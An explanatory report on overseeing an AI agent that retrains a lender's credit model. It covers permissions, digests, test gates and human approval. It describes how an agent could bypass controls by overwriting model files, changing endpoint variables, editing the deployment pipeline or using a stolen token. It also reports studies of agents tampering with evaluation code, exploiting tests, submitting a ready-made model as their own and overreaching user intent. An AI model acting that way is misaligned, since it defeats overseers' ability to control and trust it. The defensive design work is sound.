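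MLflow's documentation suggests getting round this by using a separate named model for each environment. The lender could give the agent edit rights over "credit-development" and read rights over "credit-production". After approval, the deployment service would copy version 15 into "credit-production" and move the alias there. A person or the deployment service should create "credit-production", because MLflow automatically gives manage rights to the account that creates a named model.

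SageMaker uses AWS's general permission system, which has separate permissions for registering a version, updating it, changing an endpoint and deleting a version. The lender can let the agent register versions and deny it the other permissions. However, the command that registers a version can also set its approval status, so an agent that may only register models might still register version 15 as already approved. Some companies have a pipeline that deploys any version as soon as its status changes to approved. At such a company, an agent that can register a model could also promote it, unless the pipeline checks who set the status. SageMaker can also build an endpoint directly from an unregistered model file in storage.

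Permission systems change between releases, and people misread them. To find out what its own set-up allows, the lender can log in as the agent in a test copy, try every forbidden command, and repeat the test after each upgrade.

### Routes that skip the registry

A registry entry usually points to a model file stored elsewhere. An agent that can write to that storage can overwrite version 14's file with version 15's, and the registry will still list version 14 as live. The switch may go unnoticed for weeks, because the scoring service keeps the old model in memory until it next restarts. To prevent this, the lender can record a digest of each approved file. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The scoring service recomputes the digest whenever it loads a model and does not start unless the two match. The approved digest must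 be stored somewhere the agent cannot write, or the agent could replace both the file and the digest. Podala Narasimha uses the same method to fix exactly which software images run in the sandbox, and the method would also detect a changed serving container at the lender.

Another route is to change an endpoint variable, a setting that tells the scoring service where to find its model. Pointing it to version 15 promotes the new model without touching the alias, and a digest check will not catch this if it only compares the file with the registry's entry for version 15. The lender can close this route by letting only the deployment service write to production. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the system that controls the machines, so its requests must go through a gateway. The deployment service must still check each request. If it carried out whatever the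 agent asked, it would be a "confused deputy", a program that uses its broad rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Thresholds and routing rules often sit in the same settings file as harmless items such as the wording of log messages. Ordinary permissions apply to the whole file, so an agent allowed to edit the log messages can also lower the 8% cut-off. Podala Narasimha describes a similar problem in Kubernetes, where permission to change the number of running copies of a program includes permission to set it to zero. The paper proposes an admission rule that inspects each change and rejects forbidden values. The lender could write such a rule for the cut-off, or move the cut-off and the routing rules to a separate file that only the deployment service can change. The instructions for the language model that reads payslips need the same protection.

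These controls all rely on the deployment pipeline, so an agent that can edit the pipeline can remove them. It could delete the step that checks for approval and then submit version 15 in the normal way. The lender should keep the pipeline's code and the rules that define the agent's permissions in a repository where the agent can propose an edit but only a named person can merge it. Podala Narasimha assigns the permission rules to a platform team, so that an agent cannot widen its access by editing files in its own workspace.

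### Permissions graded by environment

Podala Narasimha also varies an agent's freedom with where it is working and the action it is attempting. The table lists the paper's levels and adds examples from the lender.

| Kind of action | Example at the lender | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Compare old scores with defaults | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
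| Propose | Suggest a new cut-off for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Act | Change an endpoint | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to people | Needs approval |
| Destroy | Delete a model version | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The "propose" level is the most useful for the lender, because the agent can prepare a complete change at night and leave it for someone to review in the morning.

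The scheme fits credit models less well in development. Software teams can usually let an agent experiment there because nothing reaches customers until someone releases it, but the model file an agent trains in development is the one that will later score applicants. If the agent changes the training script or the selection of loans used for training, it can affect live decisions months later, and a reviewer who checks only the deployment step will miss the change. The lender should review training scripts and data queries as strictly as production code.

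Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, supports the scheme with arguments but no measurements. The paper maps ten threats to the layers of defence meant to stop them and walks through four imagined incidents. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file telling the agent to shut down a payment service, and the attack has to get past three controls. The paper leaves for later any tests of how often attacks would succeed or how much the controls would slow down work.

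Two of its examples also show how easily such rules can go wrong. The table lets an agent act freely in development, but the sample gateway policy permits disruptive actions only in production, with approval, so it would block them in development. That error is overly cautious, but the sample admission rule has a more serious gap. Podala Narasimha argues that the rule works even if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token, but it applies only to accounts in the agents' own group. It would not stop an agent that found an engineer's token, much as the agent at PocketOS found Crane's. A rule that let only the deployment service change the live credit model would cover that case.

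## Automated tests that a candidate model must pass

Permissions can keep the agent from promoting version 15, but the lender also needs an automated gate, a set of tests that check whether each candidate is any good. A program with its own account runs the tests, and the deployment service rejects any version that hasn't passed. A person still decides on the candidates that pass.

### Scoring the same loans twice

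The gate uses version 14 and version 15 to score past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, then compares each version's predictions with those outcomes. Both versions must score the same loans. If version 14 were tested on last year's borrowers and version 15 on this year's, a difference in accuracy might only mean that one group was easier to predict.

A candidate model can have higher overall accuracy and still get cases wrong that the old model got right. Suppose version 14 is right about 9,000 of 10,000 loans and version 15 is right about 9,100. Version 15 may have fixed 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 400 and made 300. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls new mistakes negative flips and divides them by all the cases, which gives 3.0% in the second scenario. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides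 them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. A written limit on negative flips should state the denominator, because the two rates differ more as the old model's accuracy falls. In *AgentDevel* (2026), a release process for language-model agents, the gate's decision on each candidate depends on both how many cases it fixes and how many it breaks.

An average over all customers can hide a loss in one group. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for agents to train language models. With one small base model, the model trained by the paper's own method averaged 45.3 over six tests and the one trained by a rival method averaged 45.1, so a gate based only on the average would select the first. But on graduate science questions, the first scored 16.1 and the second scored 30.8. The lender should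 therefore repeat the comparison for the self-employed, for people with short credit histories and for any group that discrimination law protects.

*ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining agents in company workflows, sets a minimum score for each category of case and fails any new version that falls below one of them. The minimums stay tied to the original version because a test that compares each version only with the previous one can let quality decline gradually. Ten releases that each lose an allowed 0.5% of the good decisions could together lose almost 5%. ESCROW also tests later versions on cases that earlier versions fixed, so that a new change cannot undo those fixes unnoticed.

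Any such rule is less reliable for small groups. If the test set contains only 200 self-employed borrowers, one loan moves their score by half a point, so a small drop may be due to chance rather than a real decline. The lender can add loans from more months to the test set or send the candidate to a human reviewer with a warning that the evidence is limited.

### The best of fifty candidates

An agent can train fifty variants of version 15 overnight and submit the one with the highest score. That score is probably too high, because the winner of a large field tends to have been lucky as well as good. In symbols, if Δ̂(c) is the measured gain of candidate c over the live model, then

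E[max Δ̂(c)] ≥ max E[Δ̂(c)],

where E is the average over repeated draws of the test data and max picks the best candidate. Suppose all fifty variants are exactly as good as version 14, and chance shifts each measured gain by about half a point (one standard deviation). If their errors were independent, the best of the fifty would appear about 1.1 points better than version 14.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an apparent gain misleads people who update ordinary models of tabular data. He accepted every update with a positive measured gain, then scored those updates on data not used to select them. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. The share was 38% to 64% for measured gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

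His remedy uses separate data to choose an update and to judge it. BRIDGE splits the labelled cases into three parts, picks the best candidate on two of them, judges it on the third, and rotates until each part has been used for judging. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if 95% of the resampled gains exceed half a point. The share of worthless updates fell to between 0% and 1.7%. Just setting some data aside for judging did nearly as well, at 0% to 3.2%, though BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates. BRIDGE also rejected many good updates, keeping 34% to 80% of those worth more than half a point that the simple rule accepted.

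The work is a preprint by one author, and most of his candidates were new thresholds and mixtures of models he had already trained, so they are closer to moving the lender's cut-off than to retraining. Rotation also needs a choice that a program can repeat three times. Sunaryono's search ran through 173 listed settings, but an agent that makes up its procedure as it works will not do the same thing twice. The plain method of keeping some loans for judging and never showing them to the agent suits the lender better.

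Even hidden loans become a less reliable test with repeated use. If the agent can submit fifty candidates to the gate and see each score, it is again using the final test to choose a model. The lender can limit the number of attempts, return only a pass or a fail, and replace the loans as newer ones reach maturity. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the search scored each trial on half the examples in each final test, except for one health test, from which it used 50. The final averages came within a point of the search averages, but because so many examples overlapped, this agreement is weak evidence that the gains would hold on new questions.

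### Locking the test data and the test code

The agent could also raise its score by changing the code that computes it. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested agents on three machine-learning tasks and found attempts to tamper with the evaluation in about half of the runs. Locking the evaluation code ended these attempts but increased running time by a median of 25% to 31%. In scripted attacks, locking the code prevented only tampering with it, and hiding the test data prevented only training on that data. Using both defences prevented both attacks.

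*ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measured how often coding agents exploit the tests they are supposed to satisfy, found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks. When the agents could read the tests but not edit them, their performance recovered, though some kinds of cheating continued. The lender can avoid most of this trade-off by having two sets of loans. The agent may study the development set freely and write any tests it likes for it, but only the gate's account can read the final set.

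The gate should also use its own clean copy of the test code instead of the agent's workspace, and treat the model file as untrusted. Several common Python formats allow a model file to run code as it loads, so version 15 could in principle interfere with the program testing it. The lender can load the model in a sandbox that receives the applications but not the outcomes, and have a separate program compare the predictions with the outcomes.

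### Copied loans and substituted models

Digests can also help the gate check what the agent trained on. Liu and colleagues record a digest for every data source so an auditor can later establish exactly which data went into a model. The lender's training service can do the same. It can also compute a digest for each loan record and look for matches between the training data and the final test, which would show that the candidate was trained on test records and their answers.

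This catches only exact copies. If the agent's query rounds the income field or adds a column, every digest changes. Developers of language models face a harder problem, because a test question can reappear as a paraphrase or a translation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's language models, describes a search for such copies in which another model judged the likely matches. According to the report, 20,671 training samples were removed, only about 0.09% of the total, but they matched 6% of the test questions. For loans, the lender can match on customer and loan numbers, which also catches borrowers with several loans who might otherwise appear in both the training and test data.

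Detecting the problem afterwards from the model alone is much less reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this on medical language models, and for one exam dataset the method missed the training data in every model. The method did worse when the available test sets were small. Keeping the agent away from the final loans is therefore a better use of effort than looking for traces of them in version 15.

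Detecting a substituted model requires checking where the file came from. One agent in PostTrainBench submitted a ready-made model as its own work, and an accuracy test alone would have accepted it. Liu and colleagues prevent this by letting their workflow train only from the assigned starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). At the lender, the training service would record the digests of the code, the data, any starting checkpoint and the finished file. The gate would then reject any candidate whose digest does not match the output of a recorded job. This check would establish that version 15 came from the approved process, but it would not catch a poor choice of data.

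### Akhtyamov's admission rule

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, gives a rule with a number for every threshold, including how much better a candidate must be and how many earlier successes it may undo. He designed it for a credit pipeline in which language-model agents screen the owners of companies that apply for loans. A compliance check either flags an alert about an owner or clears it. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent may edit only the harness, meaning the instructions, the tool calls and the choice of checks.

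| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h, h′ | The live harness and the candidate |
| x, y(x) | A past case and its correct answer |
| H_sel | The past cases that the gate uses, labelled under the current rules |
| C | The cases in H_sel that h answers correctly |
| k | The kind of error the candidate should reduce: false positives or missed flags |
| n_k | The number of cases in H_sel where that error is possible |
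| b | Among those n_k cases, the number that h gets wrong and h′ gets right |
| c | Among those n_k cases, the number that h gets right and h′ gets wrong |
| ĝ | The net reduction in errors, (b − c)/n_k |
| v | The estimated variance of ĝ, (b + c)/n_k² − (b − c)²/n_k³ |
| z | 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% interval |
| ε | The tolerance for new mistakes, 0.005 |

The gate admits h′ only if it meets both conditions:

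ĝ − z√v > 0

(number of cases in C where h′(x) ≠ y(x)) / (number of cases in C) ≤ ε

The first test requires an improvement too large to be explained by chance. Cases on which the two versions agree cancel out, so the uncertainty comes from the b + c cases on which they differ. The second test allows the candidate to get wrong at most 0.5% of the cases that the live version gets right, whatever kind of error the candidate was meant to fix.

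One rejected edit shows why a gate needs both. Many false positives in the simulation concerned people with a formal designation, one of the five types of alert. The edit told the compliance check to stop treating a designation as a reason to flag anyone. False positives are possible only where the correct answer is "clear", and there were 4,561 such cases. The edit removed 287 false positives and added 4, so

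ĝ = (287 − 4)/4,561 = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.

The square root of v is 0.0036, and 1.96 times that is 0.7 points. The interval is 5.5 to 6.9 points, well above zero, so the edit passes the first condition.

The edit fails the second condition. The live harness answered 6,696 cases correctly, and a tolerance of 0.5% allows the edit to get at most 33 of those wrong. It got 864 wrong, or 12.9%, because it also cleared designated owners whom the check should have flagged. The first condition could not detect these errors because it counted only the cases where "clear" was the right answer.

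Changes that fix the failure that prompted them but break something that used to work seem to be common. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a gate that replayed old cases rejected 383 proposed changes, and 55% of them were of this kind.

### Ninety simulated runs

Akhtyamov tested the rule in a simulation. Each run had 23,000 alerts, and the definition of a correct answer changed after 70% of them, as if a supervisor had reinterpreted the law. A program then proposed edits to the harness, and Akhtyamov measured the result on the last 15% of the alerts. The 90 runs covered three kinds of reinterpretation at three degrees of severity, with ten random seeds for each combination. The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the program received many examples of false positives and very few of missed flags.

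The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidates. Akhtyamov tested these on the other half of the past cases, which the gate never used, and found none that increased errors. He then replaced the gate with a check that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors in recent alerts. This check admitted 550 candidates, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the pipeline ended up missing more than 10% of the alerts it should have flagged. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate and then the missed-flag rate that Akhtyamov reported, in percent.

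| Reinterpretation | No edits | Edits without the gate | Edits with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold, medium | 28.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Fewer types of alert count, medium | 36.9 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 79.7 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Ownership measured along the whole chain, medium | 27.4 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 32.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Ownership measured along the whole chain, severe | 34.5 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 48.0 | 18.1 / 1.8 |

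To anyone watching only false positives, the ungated pipeline would have seemed to work perfectly. The lender sees only the opposite kind of error. It learns which approved borrowers default, but never which refused applicants would have repaid, so an agent that learns from visible errors will refuse more and more people.

A fixed program with a random error rate of 2% stood in for the screening agent, and a random search over a short list of edits, which always included the right repair, stood in for the agent proposing changes, so the experiment used no language model. All the data are synthetic, Akhtyamov is the only author, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. He also calls his search for harmful admissions weak. The two halves of the past cases are alternate alerts from one stream, labelled by one rule, so an edit that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other.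 The contrast with the ungated runs is better evidence, although its size depends on his assumption that analysts check only 5% of cleared alerts.

### Correct changes that the gate rejected

In another set of runs, Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases after the reinterpretation. The gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct harness 470 times. Under the old labels, correctly clearing an alert that the old rule flagged counts as a mistake, so better repairs score worse. He proposes that the compliance team write the new rule as a short program and apply it to the stored facts of each case. The agent can then search for a repair, but people have defined what counts as correct, and a mistake in their program would misdirect both the agent's search and the gate's decisions.

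A default is a recorded event, so reinterpretation can't change the lender's labels. But the newest loans with known outcomes may predate the drift that led the agent to train version 15, and version 14 may still be the better model on those loans. The gate should give the most weight to the latest loans that have had time to default, and the people reading the result should know how old the loans are.

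The tolerance caused a different failure because it was too small for the 2% random error. When the severe reinterpretation measured ownership along the whole chain, the gate blocked the correct repair in five of ten seeds, which is why false positives stayed at 18.1%. In some cases the old harness applied the wrong rule, but a random error made its answer right. The repaired harness applies the right rule to the same case, and the same random error makes its answer wrong. A rough calculation from Akhtyamov's published rates suggests that the repair changed about 1,700 answers, so about 34 would go wrong in this way, while the tolerance allowed about 31. Raising ε to 1% let the repair through in all ten seeds and admitted nothing harmful. Akhtyamov suggests scaling the tolerance to the noise expected in the cases that a candidate changes.

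Lending is much noisier than this simulation. Suppose that of the 1,200 applicants version 14 approves on an ordinary day, 1,164 repay and 36 default. Version 15 would have refused 50 of them, of whom 45 repay and 5 default. Under Akhtyamov's second condition, version 15 has spoiled 45 of 1,164 correct decisions, or 3.9%, nearly eight times the limit. But a cut-off of 8% makes sense only if a default costs the lender about 11.5 times what it earns from a repaid loan. Avoiding 5 defaults is then worth as much as 57 repaid loans, so version 15 makes the lender more money despite turning away 45 customers who would have repaid. The lender should weigh errors by their cost, or compare the predicted probabilities, and use a strict limit on spoiled decisions only where the right answer is clear from the facts.

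*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for whether a gate does more good than harm:

παG > (1 − π)βL

Here π is the share of candidates that are beneficial, G is their average gain, and L is the average loss from harmful candidates. The gate accepts a share α of the beneficial candidates and a share β of the harmful ones. Suppose one candidate in ten is beneficial, the gate accepts 80% of those, and the average loss is three times the average gain. The gate must then accept fewer than 3% of the harmful candidates to produce a net gain on average.

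Adding a test helps only if it catches mistakes the other tests miss. If two independent tests each pass 10% of harmful candidates, only 1% will pass both, but if both tests miss the same candidates, 10% will still get through. Two accuracy measures computed on the same loans will often miss the same candidates. Testing on loans from a later period, checking each customer group separately, or running a trial on live applications after the automated tests would add more protection than a second accuracy measure.

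### Whether an agent may change the weights at all

Akhtyamov goes further than a gate and argues that an agent should be able to edit only the harness, because "weights cannot be diffed into named changes". A reviewer can read an edited instruction line by line, see what prompted it and restore the old text, but he says a weight update is continuous and has no such list of changes. Under his rule, the lender's agent could not train version 15.

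Banks, however, have long approved retrained models by testing how they behave. Akhtyamov himself says that supervisors of bank models expect a versioned object with an owner, a test result and an approval, and version 15 can have all of these. It is a fixed file with a registry number and a digest, and the lender trained it in response to a drift alert and can still go back to version 14. His objection applies to a model that keeps learning while it is in use, since there is never a finished version to test, but not to a lender that retrains in separate steps. Sunaryono's gate needs only the two models' predictions and the correct answers, so the lender can use it to test a retrained model without anyone reading the weights. If version 14 is a scoring formula with twenty coefficients, a reviewer can also compare the old and new coefficients directly.

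*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) shows that changes to a neural network's weights can be reviewed. O'Hare builds a published decision rule into a small network. An organisation that wants an exception submits a short declaration, for instance that one electronic part needs a stricter voltage limit. A neutral body works out the weight change from the declaration, checks it on every valid input, and can later remove it exactly. This method doesn't help much with version 15, because retraining changes every weight at once. O'Hare accepts that people must test unrestricted weight edits for side effects, and that for a network built only from a rule, a plain table of exceptions would make the same decisions.

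Readable edits can also do damage. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, each rule added to the harness had passed the gate individually, but performance declined in some runs as the rules accumulated. Akhtyamov's simulation tested the gate but assumed the ban on weight changes. It cannot show whether that ban is justified, because it included no weights and no runs in which an agent retrained a model.

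His rule makes more sense for the language model that reads payslips. Retraining it could alter its behaviour on documents that no test covers, whereas after an edit to an instruction the reviewer at least knows where to look. For the credit model, the lender has thousands of loans with known outcomes to test against, and no change to the harness can update version 14 to reflect how borrowers behave now. Akhtyamov accepts that engineers must still handle whatever instructions cannot express, so even a lender that followed his rule would have people retraining the credit model and would need a gate for their versions too.

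## Human approval and its limits

When version 15 passes the automated gate, someone at the lender still has to decide whether to use it. The gate can count the applicants whom version 14 would have approved and version 15 would refuse, but a person has to judge whether the lender should turn them away. To do that, they need to understand the change and have time to examine it. Agents make this harder because they can produce changes faster than people can read them.

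### Who approves what

The validator judges whether the tests show that version 15 predicts defaults better than version 14. The model owner, here the head of consumer credit, decides whether the gain is worth the loss of customers. Operations judges whether the new version will run properly and whether staff could reverse the change at the proposed hour. Compliance checks that the lender can lawfully make the new decisions and explain them to the people it refuses.

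If all four had to approve every change, they would spend most of their time on trivial ones. The choice of approvers should depend on how much harm a change could do and how much of that harm the lender could undo. Moving the alias back to version 14 takes seconds, but it doesn't reverse decisions already made using version 15. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) lists sending emails and transferring money among the actions that cannot be undone. The lender cannot recall a loan just because a faulty model approved it, and an applicant it wrongly refused may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

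| Change | Possible harm | What the lender can undo | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a log message | None to applicants | Everything | An engineer who did not propose it |
| Add a machine to the scoring service | Higher costs | Everything except the money spent | Operations |
| Update the serving container | Different scores from the same model file | The software, but not decisions already made | Validator and operations |
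| Promote a retrained model such as version 15 | About 80 changed decisions a day | The model, but not loans already paid out | Validator, model owner and operations |
| Lower the cut-off from 8% to 6% | 240 more refusals a day | The setting, but not the loss of customers | Validator, model owner and compliance |
| Replace the scoring formula with another type of model | New errors and new reasons for refusal | The model, but not decisions already made | All four |
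| Delete an old model version | No way back to that version | Nothing | Model owner and operations |
| Return to version 14 in an emergency | Return of version 14's known errors | The switch, but not decisions made meanwhile | Operator on duty, then model owner and validator the next working day |

Compliance should also review version 15 if the gate finds a worse result for a group that discrimination law protects.

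*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents that run networks and cloud services. Each level of authority has its own permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and rollback duties. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. That gap supports Podala Narasimha's levels, which give an agent more freedom to propose changes in production than to make them.

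In an emergency, waiting for approval may do more harm than acting, so the operator on duty can restore version 14 first and explain afterwards. This exception should cover only changes that reduce risk, such as restoring an approved version or sending applications to human underwriters. Promoting a new candidate should still require approval, however urgent the need, because nobody has yet established that the candidate is safer than the model it would replace. The lender should also count its emergency changes, since a rising number may mean that staff are using the emergency route to avoid a slow approval queue.

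### A named owner

Suppose version 15 turns out to refuse too many self-employed applicants. Anna delegated the training, the agent chose the data, the validator accepted the tests and an operator scheduled the release. Each person can truthfully point to someone else's part. Before the release, the lender should therefore name one person who answers for the results of using the model, regardless of who or what built it. The agent cannot fill this role because the lender cannot discipline it.

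The head of consumer credit also needs the authority to refuse version 15 or have it withdrawn at any hour, and enough staff to have it examined properly. An owner without these takes the blame for decisions they could not influence. A named deputy should cover nights and holidays. The validator should not be the owner, because someone who answers for a model's commercial results has a reason to overlook its faults.

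### What the approver needs to see

The approver should first see how decisions would change. Totals such as 50 new refusals and 30 new approvals a day can hide a problem, for example if 20 of the 50 refusals go to self-employed applicants, who submit only a tenth of all applications. The approver needs a breakdown by applicant group next to the overall accuracy.

The report should also list every failed test, even if a later attempt passed, and say how many candidates the agent tried, since the top scorer out of fifty will look better than it is. The rollback plan should name the model version and settings to restore, the person who will restore them, and the results that would trigger a rollback.

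The gate's account should write this report from its own results, and the approver should read any explanation the agent adds last. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI approver that checks an agent's commands before they run. The approver sees the user's messages and the commands but not the agent's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the outputs of the agent's tools, the approver became worse at catching overreaching actions. People may react differently, but reading the agent's explanation last takes the lender almost no extra effort.

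Large changes are also harder to review. Salesforce reports that AI-generated changes often span several parts of a program, and that reviewers then check them only superficially or approve what they don't fully understand. If the agent proposes changing both the training data and the cut-off, it should submit two separate changes wherever the lender can test each on its own.

### An approval for one candidate only

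Suppose the validator, the model owner and operations approve version 15 of a credit model, and that night the agent retrains it with another month of loan data added. If the approval names only "the retrained credit model", the deployment service could release the new version, which nobody has examined.

The approvers should therefore sign a digest instead of a name. The digest should cover the whole release bundle, meaning the model file and the input definitions, thresholds, settings and software that must match it, because a digest of the model file alone would not detect a change to the cut-off. The gate computes a digest for each part, lists these digests, and computes a digest of the list, so a change to any part alters the final digest. Before release, the deployment service repeats the calculation and stops if the result differs from the digest the approvers signed.

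The approval should also name the version that the candidate will replace, and it should expire after perhaps seven days. The approvers compared version 15 with the live model on that week's applicants. If someone has since moved the cut-off or promoted another version, that comparison is out of date and the approval should lapse immediately. Each approval should permit only one release, so that if the company returns to version 14, nobody can release version 15 again without a new decision.

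Anthropic's AI approver also misinterpreted vague permission. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it approved 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. A program that compares two digests does not have to interpret what the user authorised.

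### Thirty candidates and fifteen days

Suppose agents working on all of the lender's models submit 30 candidates a week, and each takes a validator two days to examine. That is 60 days of work a week, but three validators can supply only 15 days. They can finish seven or eight candidates a week, so after four weeks about 90 are waiting. Clearing these would take twelve weeks even if the agents submitted nothing more, and by then most would be out of date. If the validators tried to keep up, they would have half a day for each candidate.

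*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) states the general problem as an inequality in which the variety of situations people can handle, multiplied by whatever their tools add, must at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and is hard to apply directly because variety has no obvious unit. The lender can count validator-days instead, although they are a cruder measure.

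Limiting submissions makes more sense than hiring nine more validators, because agents can increase their output again more cheaply than the lender can hire. Agents may train as many candidates as their budget allows, but each model gets one place in the queue, and a newer candidate replaces the one waiting there. If this rule and the gate leave six candidates a week, validation takes 12 of the 15 days and leaves three for emergencies. The lender can reduce the load further by approving a narrow class of changes in advance.

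### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized software company that set out to double its output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this increase was due to AI, and the study's main estimate of the gain within each developer's own work is 1.46 times.

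The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

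The outcomes hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about flat. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but the total number of pull requests rose faster. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that the thinner review was as good. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer merges more. Developers revert a change only when someone has noticed a fault and prefers undoing the change to repairing it. Neither measure counts undiscovered defects or service incidents. The study also could not show how many faults the missing comments would have caught, which may have been few. Such measures would be even less informative for credit models, because defaults appear so late.

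Some changes get no review at all. paddo writes that "a third more changes" now reach production unread. The figure comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from 22,000 developers. Faros, a vendor of software for measuring engineering teams, compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. It found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review by a person or an AI. Faros gives no starting level, so the share of unreviewed pull requests could have risen from about 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%. If the figure is a count rather than a share, general growth explains part of the increase, because merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2% over the same periods. The findings are correlations, so they cannot show that AI caused the change.

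Other data point the opposite way. In the projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted only reviews by a person other than the author. In the last three months of 2025, between 66.5% and 78.6% of merged AI-labelled pull requests had such a review. These results depend heavily on the projects chosen and on what counts as a review, so the lender should measure its own rate.

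### Approving out of habit

A coding agent can also ask its user for permission before individual commands, which may mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness, and Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

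The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so engineers protecting a live system might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts with an AI check. But the fall within sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because that was the same at the start and the end.

This decline is called approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to scrutinize a proposal too little because a machine made it. The experiment cannot separate the two, since a tester who approved the command may have stopped reading, or may have read it and trusted the agent. Fewer requests would help a tired approver, but an approver who trusts the agent too much needs evidence from another source, such as the gate's report.

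Users behave differently when Claude presents a whole plan, rejecting 39% of such plans. Some may just want a different plan, but they evidently consider what they are shown. The lender should therefore ask its approvers a few substantial questions, such as whether to release version 15, instead of hundreds of small ones. It can also repeat Anthropic's experiment by occasionally submitting a candidate model with a known fault, with its release blocked, and recording whether the validator finds the fault.

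Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic research in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. An engineer's personal settings cannot bypass the approval required for version 15, because the deployment service checks for it.

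### Approval boards and independent validators

Large companies often send important changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that made the change. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms manage such changes, and its *Implementing technology change* describes the firms as heavily reliant on manual testing. *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes reviewed in 2019, and that some boards had not rejected any. Major changes were still twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports the FCA's suggestion that boards were acting as "flight control", coordinating changes more than checking them.

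*Streamlining change approval*, from Google's DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) programme, summarises 2019 research in which approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed delivery and was not associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests. Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found no link between sending every change to a board and a lower failure rate, although effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability.

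These findings apply less to independent validators, even though they are also outsiders. DORA's concern is that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, whereas a validator spends two days with the data and the tests. Software teams also tend to notice failed changes quickly because something stops working, but version 15 could run without errors while making wrong predictions about a group of borrowers for months. A colleague from the same team may also share the developer's blind spots, such as a habit of splitting loans randomly between training and test data.

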